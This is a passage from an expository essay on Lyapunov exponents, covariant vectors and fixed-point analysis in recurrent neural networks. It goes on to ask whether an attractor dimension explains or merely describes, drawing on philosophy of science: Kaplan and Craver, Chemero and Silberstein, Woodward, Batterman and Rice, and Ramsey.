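Finite-time exponents also show where in the state space a network is sensitive. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* maps them for classifiers trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. The largest values form a ridge along the boundary between the classes, because two inputs on opposite sides start close together and must end far apart. The map shows which inputs the network separates, which a single long-run exponent cannot show. The paper also describes earlier work that found a limit to this approach in feedforward networks. When the networks were wide enough, the finite-time exponents were positive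 everywhere, because the final linear layer could separate the classes even if the earlier layers were untrained.

In large random networks, finite-time exponents add less information to the long-run averages. Engelken and colleagues found that fluctuations over time in the growth rate along the most unstable direction shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons.

### Covariant Lyapunov vectors

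A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a small perturbation grows, and a covariant Lyapunov vector is the direction of a perturbation that grows at that rate. Each state on the attractor has its own set of these vectors. The Jacobian maps the $i$-th vector at one state to a multiple of the $i$-th vector at the next, and a perturbation along these vectors changes length at the average rate $\lambda_i$.

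The standard QR method finds only the first covariant vector directly. It makes each later vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, but covariant vectors need not be perpendicular, so finding the rest requires a second calculation that runs backward along the trajectory. For the matrix $M$, the covariant vectors are the two eigenvectors, which are only about 0.6 degrees apart, while the QR vectors are 90 degrees apart. Small angles between covariant vectors suggest that disturbances may grow temporarily even if all the exponents are negative.

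The entries of a covariant vector show which units carry an instability. If the vector has length 1 and entries $v_1,\dots,v_N$, the effective number of units is

$$P=\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}.$$

This is 1 if a single unit carries the whole disturbance and $N$ if all units contribute equally. The value of about $N/3$ for random tanh networks follows from this formula, because independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/N$ have an average $v_i^4$ of $3/N^2$. Engelken and colleagues found the same value with threshold-linear units.

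Covariant vectors would reveal the idle subnetwork. The vectors for all the positive exponents have zero entries for the memory unit, so no unstable direction affects the output. Researchers could make the same check in a trained network by calculating how much the output changes when the state moves along each unstable vector. This would show whether the chaos reaches the output, but not what the affected units represent.

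A simpler way to locate chaos is to calculate the largest exponent separately for different parts of a network. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* did this for networks with several levels, trained to produce sequences of actions in a seemingly random order. The largest exponent of the whole network was always positive, but when the highest level had a short time constant, the exponents of the highest and middle levels on their own were negative. The researchers concluded that in that case the ability to generate chaos was spread over the whole network.

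### Fixed-point analysis

Sussillo and Barak's method looks for the fixed points that organise a network's activity, including unstable ones. For a network that follows $dx/dt=F(x)$, they define

$$q(x)=\tfrac12\lVert F(x)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state changes slowly. They start from many states that the network visits during its task and adjust each one to make $q$ smaller. At every point they find, they calculate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Jacobian, which describe how nearby states move.

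A search from 600 starting states in the three-bit network found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions. A simulation would not normally find the unstable points because trajectories move away from them, and the spectra at the eight attractors do not show them either.

The saddles explain how the network flips a bit. Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of an input pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the network closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to push it past the saddle and it settled at the new memory state. The pulse size needed to flip the bit therefore depends on the saddle, and can't be determined from the Lyapunov exponents of the stable states.

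In the sine-wave network, the method found a fixed point for each of the 51 constant inputs. Each fixed point lay in the middle of the corresponding cycle and had two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues for these directions closely matched the frequency of the sine wave.

Slowly changing states can matter as much as true fixed points. A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of its last two input pulses, so it had to remember two numbers. It stored them as a position on a two-dimensional surface where the state hardly moved during a trial of about 30 seconds. Over much longer times, the state drifted along the surface, which contained one stable fixed point and one saddle. At the stable fixed point, all the exponents are negative and the dimension is 0, so a long-run measurement there would not detect the two-number memory.

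Sussillo and Barak tested this account by replacing the network with a series of linear systems, each based on the nearest slow point. The replacement stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but moved the previous pulse's value into second place less accurately, with an error of 0.074.

The search can also miss fixed points, and Sussillo and Barak tested it only on deliberately simple tasks. Finding a fixed point does not prove that the network uses it. Two of the points in the three-bit network had no obvious role. In *Discovering alternative solutions*, the penalised networks that added up a signal had unstable fixed points but did not directly use them to store the running total. To find out whether a fixed point matters, researchers have to disturb the network near it, as Sussillo and Barak did with their pulses.

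## Can a measured dimension stand in for an explanation?

The saddles that Sussillo and Barak found in their three-bit network explain how a pulse flips a bit, while the attractor dimension of the memory states, which is 0, does not. A number that fails to explain one fact about a network may still explain another. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as an explanation, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

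### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements correspond to elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, sets out this "model-to-mechanism-mapping" (3M) constraint in detail. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between components. Under this constraint, a model that predicts well without this correspondence merely redescribes the phenomenon.

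Kaplan later clarified that a model can pass with one variable and one dependency that match the mechanism. Kaplan and Craver hold that, among models that pass, those with more relevant detail about the mechanism explain better.

The attractor dimension fails even the lenient version of this standard. It is a single number computed from the growth rates of disturbances that spread over many units, so no unit, connection or group of units corresponds to it. By this standard, the dimension is part of what needs explaining.

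The equations of an artificial network fully meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, because every variable is a unit and every weight is a connection. Yet anyone who trains a network already has all its weights and usually still wants an explanation, so more detail does not always make a better one. Kaplan and Craver ask only for *relevant* detail, but most of the work is then finding out which details are relevant.

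Their constraint does fit Engelken and colleagues' account of why the dimension peaks as coupling grows, because the saturated units in that account are parts of the network. But the account explains the dimension and does not use it to explain anything else.

### Explaining without taking the system apart

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, argue that a dynamical model is an explanation if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. In their view, it does not also have to identify parts.

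They give the example of an experiment by Olivier Oullier and colleagues, in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. With their eyes closed, their fingers moved out of phase. When they opened their eyes, the movements synchronised, and when they closed them again, the synchrony disappeared. A simple model of this needs only one parameter, whether the subjects' eyes are open, and leaves out retinas, neurons and muscles.

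Chemero and Silberstein also argue that one can study a linear system by splitting it into independent subsystems, but that the parts of a strongly nonlinear system may depend on one another too much for this to work. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2012) argue that systems neuroscience already has explanations that neither break a system into component operations nor assign those operations to particular places.

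The Lyapunov exponents of a random network are hard to assign to particular units, because about a third of the units take part in the fastest-growing disturbance, and they are not always the same ones. But lacking a location doesn't make a quantity explanatory. Gervais describes the common worry that dynamical models are "mere description", because they derive their explanatory power from prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, argues that some dynamical explanations do describe mechanisms, though more complex and distributed ones than philosophers usually consider.

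A model by Haken, Kelso and Bunz, which both sides discuss, is a useful test case. People can move their two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, or antiparallel, as mirror images. At slow speeds they can keep up either pattern, but at fast speeds only the mirror-image one. The model has a single variable $\phi$, the phase difference between the fingers, which moves downhill on the curve

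$$V(\phi)=-a\cos\phi-b\cos2\phi .$$

If $\phi$ follows $d\phi/dt=-dV/d\phi$, the mirror-image pattern at $\phi=0$ has an exponent of $-a-4b$, so it is always stable. The parallel pattern at $\phi=\pi$ has an exponent of $a-4b$, which is negative only while $b/a$ is above ¼. This ratio falls as the fingers move faster, so the exponent rises to zero and the attractor disappears. *Philosophy of Mind* presents the dynamical account, in which the loss of the attractor explains why people can't keep up the parallel pattern at speed. Kaplan and Craver object that $\phi$ is not a part of anything, so the model describes the switch without explaining it.

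Whoever is right, the dynamical account relies on the number of attractors, their positions and the exponent that reaches zero. It does not use the attractor dimension, which is 0 for both patterns, before and after the switch.

### What would change under an intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation identifies factors that would change the outcome if they were changed. Hitchcock and Woodward add that an ideal intervention on a factor affects the outcome only through that factor. For instance, someone testing whether water makes a plant grow taller should not add fertiliser to the water.

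An attractor dimension is hard to intervene on in this way because it can only be changed indirectly, through the weights, the units or the input. Different changes can raise the dimension by the same amount but affect the output differently. For example, adding an unconnected chaotic network does not change the output, whereas strengthening all the connections of a trained network may ruin it. The question "What would this network's output be if its dimension were 80 instead of 40?" therefore has no definite answer.

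Exponents explain some outcomes better than dimension does. If the largest exponent changes from −0.01 to −0.05 per step, error signals fade about five times as fast in the long run, whatever caused the change. Gradient flossing intervenes on exponents, though imperfectly, because it also changes many other things about the weights.

A researcher can measure a network's Lyapunov exponents by following disturbances forward as it runs, without any target or error, and then predict how quickly error signals would fade if training began. This makes "the gradient vanishes because the exponents are negative" informative, even if the relation is mathematical and not causal. Error signals and disturbances pass through the same product of Jacobians, so the statement may only describe the same fact twice. It could still be an explanation, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches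 to Scientific Explanation* notes that interventionists need not deny that non-causal explanations exist. Explaining why the exponents are negative requires an account of the weights and the saturation of the units.

### Showing which details do not matter

Ross defends a kind of explanation that works by leaving out the mechanism. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin classified neurons by how their firing rate depends on the current injected into them. A class I neuron starts firing at a very low rate and fires steadily faster as the current increases. Most neurons in the mammalian cortex and some in crustaceans behave this way, even though their molecular make-up varies enormously. A single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of ion channel, and there are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone.

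Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed in 1986 that one can transform all models with the same kind of transition from rest to firing into a single equation,

$$\theta'=(1-\cos\theta)+(1+\cos\theta)\,r .$$

Here $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and $r$ represents the input. When $r$ is negative, the neuron rests. When $r$ is positive, substituting $v=\tan(\theta/2)$ turns the equation into $v'=v^2+r$, and one full cycle takes time $\pi/\sqrt r$. The firing rate is therefore $\sqrt r/\pi$, which starts at zero and doubles when the input quadruples, as class I behaviour requires.

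Ross argues that this explains the shared behaviour but fails the 3M constraint, because $\theta$ describes the whole neuron and $r$ comes from outside it. A mechanism can explain why one neuron behaves this way, but adding its details to an explanation of the whole class would make that explanation worse, because the details don't apply to the other neurons.

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) defends the general view. It holds that minimal models explain because of an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, not because the models share features with those systems. Ross makes a related point that matters for any summary number. The equation alone might only describe class I neurons, so the explanation also needs the mathematical steps that reduce the different models to it.

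Similarly, two large random networks with the same coupling strength have nearly the same Lyapunov spectrum even though their weights are completely different. Reporting that both have a dimension of 80 only describes this pattern. Clark's derivation explains it by showing that the effects of individual weights average out, leaving only their variance. The pattern also doesn't extend to every random network, since those with a few very strong weights can have a lower dimension.

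In *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, Marc Lange objects that Batterman and Rice can't account for why the minimal model explains the real systems and not the other way round. If belonging to the same class is what matters, a detailed model of a crab neuron should explain the simple equation just as well. Lange also argues that their view risks becoming the one they reject, because systems for which the same details are irrelevant have that irrelevance in common. A possible reply to the first objection is that the explanation concerns the pattern across the whole class, and no single member, simple or detailed, explains that pattern by itself.

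The main difficulty with trained networks is that many of their details do matter. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward associates mechanisms in biology with finely tuned organisation and argues that many biological systems need explanations that are less mechanistic. Shuffling the weights of a large random network produces another random network with almost the same dimension, but shuffling the weights of a network trained to store three bits would almost certainly destroy the memory, even though their mean and variance would stay the same. An explanation that keeps only the overall statistics of the weights can therefore account for the random network's dimension but not for the trained network's memory.

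Some explanations describe what a system computes without describing its mechanism. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) defends these computational explanations as a distinct kind. One example is normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of neurons. This description is abstract, since different circuits can normalise in different ways, but it specifies how the output depends on the input. An attractor dimension is just as abstract but doesn't specify that relationship.

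### Does a dimension explain or only describe?

The best argument that a dimension explains something goes roughly like this:

1. A quantity explains a fact if the fact depends on it in a way that supports predictions about other cases.
2. Some facts about a network depend on its attractor dimension in this way, such as how many variables a faithful copy needs.
3. The dimension is not an artefact of how we describe the network, because smooth changes of coordinates leave it the same.
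4. The dimension therefore explains some facts about the network.

The opposing argument is:

1. The dimension summarises how the network moves.
2. A summary of some behaviour does not explain that behaviour.
3. Networks with the same dimension can do different tasks, and networks with different dimensions can do the same task.
4. The dimension therefore describes the network and explains nothing about it.

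The opposing conclusion, that the dimension explains nothing at all, is too strong. The argument's second premise is right, but a summary of one thing can explain another. A gas's temperature summarises the motion of its molecules, so it doesn't explain that motion, but it can explain why wax in the gas melts. The third premise concerns only the network's task, so it can't rule out that the dimension explains something else.

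Kaplan and Craver would reject the first premise of the argument in favour because they require an explanation to map onto a mechanism. Woodward would accept something close to the premise but ask whether the dependence holds under interventions. Even if every premise is accepted, the conclusion is modest, because "some facts" need not include anything about the task. The argument starts from the dimension's effect on model size, so it doesn't establish why the network gives the right answers.

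### Sorting by the fact to be explained

Chemero and Silberstein favour pluralism, the view that dynamical and mechanistic explanations of the same system answer different questions. This view also works for the Lyapunov spectrum.

| Fact to be explained | What explains it | Role of the attractor dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast fails after a certain time | Largest exponent and the starting error | None |
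| Error signals vanish over many steps | Exponents, or finite-time growth rates for short spans | None |
| The state hardly ever comes back close to an earlier one | Attractor dimension | Explains it |
| A model with few variables can't copy the attractor | Attractor dimension | Explains it |
| The dimension peaks as coupling grows | Saturation of the units | Is the fact explained |
| A pulse flips a stored bit | Input weights, saddle and readout | None |

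The failure of forecasts is the clearest success for an exponent. If a starting error $\varepsilon$ grows at the rate $\lambda_1$, it reaches a size $\Delta$ after about

$$t=\frac{\ln(\Delta/\varepsilon)}{\lambda_1}.$$

In a large random network at $g=1.5$, $\lambda_1$ is 0.047, so an error of one millionth in the starting state takes about 245 time units to reach 0.1, where the forecast fails. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would delay this by only 49 units. At $g=2.5$, where $\lambda_1$ is 0.176, the forecast would fail after about 65 units. These are the "what if" answers that Woodward asks for in an explanation.

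The attractor dimension doesn't appear in the formula for how long a forecast stays accurate. A network of 10,000 units has about ten times the dimension of a 1,000-unit network with the same coupling strength, but nearly the same largest Lyapunov exponent. An error of a given size in a typical unit therefore takes about the same time to spoil a forecast in both.

The dimension does explain why another forecasting method fails. The method is to search a long recording for an earlier state close to the present one and assume that the network will do what it did then. On an attractor of dimension $D$, finding a state within a tenth of the attractor's width of the present one takes roughly $10^D$ independent states. That is about 115 states for the Lorenz system and about $10^{80}$ for a network with a dimension of 80.

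Networks with the same Lyapunov spectrum can compute different functions, so neither the exponents nor the attractor dimension can explain why a network gives a particular output for a particular input.

Researchers who want a measure relevant to a task can choose one that includes the input and the readout. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (Obst and Boedecker, 2013) reviews several. One is memory capacity, which scores how well a linear readout can recover the input from $k$ steps ago and adds up the scores for all delays. The linear unit that halves its old state at each step and one that keeps only a hundredth of it both have conditional dimension 0, but their scores differ. In the first, the latest input scores 0.75, the one before it 0.19 and the one before that 0.05. In the second, the latest input scores 0.9999.

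Even these scores measure how much information a network retains, not how it uses that information. Obst and Boedecker list how much a network remembers and how it implements a function as separate questions.

### What a dimension of 80 rules out

Suppose a chaotic network of 1,000 units runs without input and has an attractor dimension of 80. How few variables could a simpler model with its own smooth update rule have and still reproduce the attractor?

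Suppose a network's attractor has dimension 80. A model needs at least 80 variables to reproduce that attractor up to a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, because such a change preserves dimension. A model with 50 variables has a 50-dimensional state space, which cannot contain an 80-dimensional attractor.

The upper figure comes from embedding theorems, which give conditions for a set to keep its structure when mapped into another space. Hassler Whitney proved the original version for smooth surfaces in 1936, and Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli extended it to fractal sets in 1991. If a set has box-counting dimension $D$, almost every smooth map into a space with more than $2D$ dimensions sends different points to different points. For $D=80$, $2D$ is 160, so 161 randomly weighted sums of the units' activity would almost certainly be enough to tell all states on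 the attractor apart.

The factor of two comes from counting pairs. Choosing two states on the attractor gives $80+80=160$ degrees of freedom. For both states to land on the same point in a copy with 161 variables, 161 coordinates have to agree, which is more conditions than degrees of freedom, so typically no pair satisfies them. For a closed loop, which has dimension 1, the theorem gives 3 variables. A loop of string that crosses itself on a table still crosses itself after a small nudge, but in three dimensions a nudge can lift one strand clear of the other.

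The true minimum lies between the two bounds. A loop, for example, fits in two dimensions when drawn as a circle. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of 2.06, so its bounds are 3 and 5, and Lorenz's equations use 3.

The figures of 80 and 161 depend on several assumptions:

- **The type of dimension.** The Kaplan–Yorke formula is only conjectured to give the information dimension, and the embedding theorem uses the box-counting dimension, which can be larger. The number of positive exponents gives a safer lower limit, because a smooth system's attractor normally contains smooth surfaces with that many dimensions. In random tanh networks near the onset of chaos, this is roughly half the attractor dimension, or about 40 here.
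- **The dynamics of the copy.** The theorem guarantees that each copied state has a definite next state. It doesn't guarantee a smooth rule for the surrounding space, or that the copy attracts nearby states. A trained reservoir with a positive transverse exponent fails in just this way.
- **No input and no noise.** The bound says nothing useful about the conditional dimension. The linear unit with a long memory has a conditional dimension of 0 but still needs one variable. A model with its own random noise can also have far fewer than 80 variables and match some of the network's statistics, though not its individual trajectories.

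Within these limits, the result shows that any deterministic ten-variable model of this network leaves out part of the motion, however well it fits the recordings.

### Why a simple account may still be right

The part an explanation leaves out may not matter for the task, because attractor dimension includes structure at arbitrarily fine scales, even fluctuations too small to affect any output.

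Suppose the network stores three bits and also fluctuates chaotically around whichever memory it holds, with an attractor dimension of 80. No smooth autonomous model with fewer than 80 variables can copy its trajectories. But a rule with three binary variables, each set to the sign of the latest pulse on its channel, may predict the output correctly every time.

To say when such an account works, let $\pi(x)$ be the coarse description of a state $x$, here the three signs. The account needs rules $f$ and $q$ such that

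$$\pi\big(G(x,u)\big)=f\big(\pi(x),u\big),\qquad z=q\big(\pi(x)\big),$$

where $G$ is the network's update rule, $u$ is the input and $z$ is the output. The next coarse state must depend only on the current coarse state and the input, and the output must depend only on the coarse state. The embedding bound doesn't apply because $\pi$ deliberately sends many different states to the same description.

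The condition on the next state is harder to meet. If the coarse description is the output itself, the condition on $z$ holds automatically, but the condition on the next state usually fails because the next output depends on more than the current output and input.

Chaos can also make a coarse account fail, because small differences grow. If the fluctuations occasionally push the state past a saddle, a bit flips without a pulse and the three-bit rule predicts the wrong output. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the discarded variables improve predictions of later outputs. If they don't, the coarse account is adequate for the task, whatever the attractor dimension. Otherwise, it omits something relevant, which researchers can't identify from the dimension alone.

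### Does a spectrum count against representations?

Researchers often say that a network's internal states represent things, such as the latest pulse or the direction an animal is facing. In the 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation, which Ramsey calls the job-description challenge. Responding reliably to something isn't enough. A gun's firing pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger and then sets off the cartridge, but it is only a link in a causal chain, and saying that it represents the pull adds nothing. A map is a better example of a representation because its layout mirrors the terrain and a traveller uses it in place of the terrain to choose a route.

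Some philosophers hope that dynamical explanation can do without representations. Chemero and Silberstein give two reasons why dynamical explanation and the rejection of representations often go together. If the environment is part of the system being explained, the brain has less need to represent it. If the brain's dynamics are mostly self-organised, their structure comes from the brain and so does not represent the environment. Walter Freeman and colleagues took the second view when they modelled the rabbit's olfactory bulb as a chaotic system that odours merely perturb.

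Walmsley (2017), in *Please Explain*, notes that opponents of representation need to offer an alternative explanation of cognition, and discusses dynamical explanation as one candidate. A Lyapunov spectrum might seem to help because we can compute it without saying what any state represents, and it accounts for facts about the network.

We can measure a network's dynamics without referring to representations, but that isn't evidence that the network has none. Suppose a network stores a bit after an input pulse ends, and a readout that doesn't feed back into the network uses the bit to make a later decision. The bit arguably serves as a representation, because the readout uses it in place of the pulse. If we disconnect the readout, nothing uses the bit and it loses that role. The network's spectrum is the same in both cases, so it can't settle whether the bit represents anything.

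The spectrum also cannot confirm that a structure resembling a map is used as one. The ring of activity in the mouse head-direction system mirrors the circle of possible directions, which makes it a good candidate for a map-like representation. Whether it meets Ramsey's challenge depends on whether other brain areas use it to steer or navigate. A model that holds each heading at a fixed point has an attractor dimension of 0 whether or not other areas use the ring.

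Growth rates can still rule out some proposed explanations. If every step at least halves the distance between any two states that receive the same input, a difference that an input made 100 steps ago has shrunk by a factor of at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. With realistic noise, no readout could use the present state as a record of that input. This argument holds only if every step brings all pairs of states closer together, which is a much stronger condition than a negative Lyapunov exponent, as the delay line shows.
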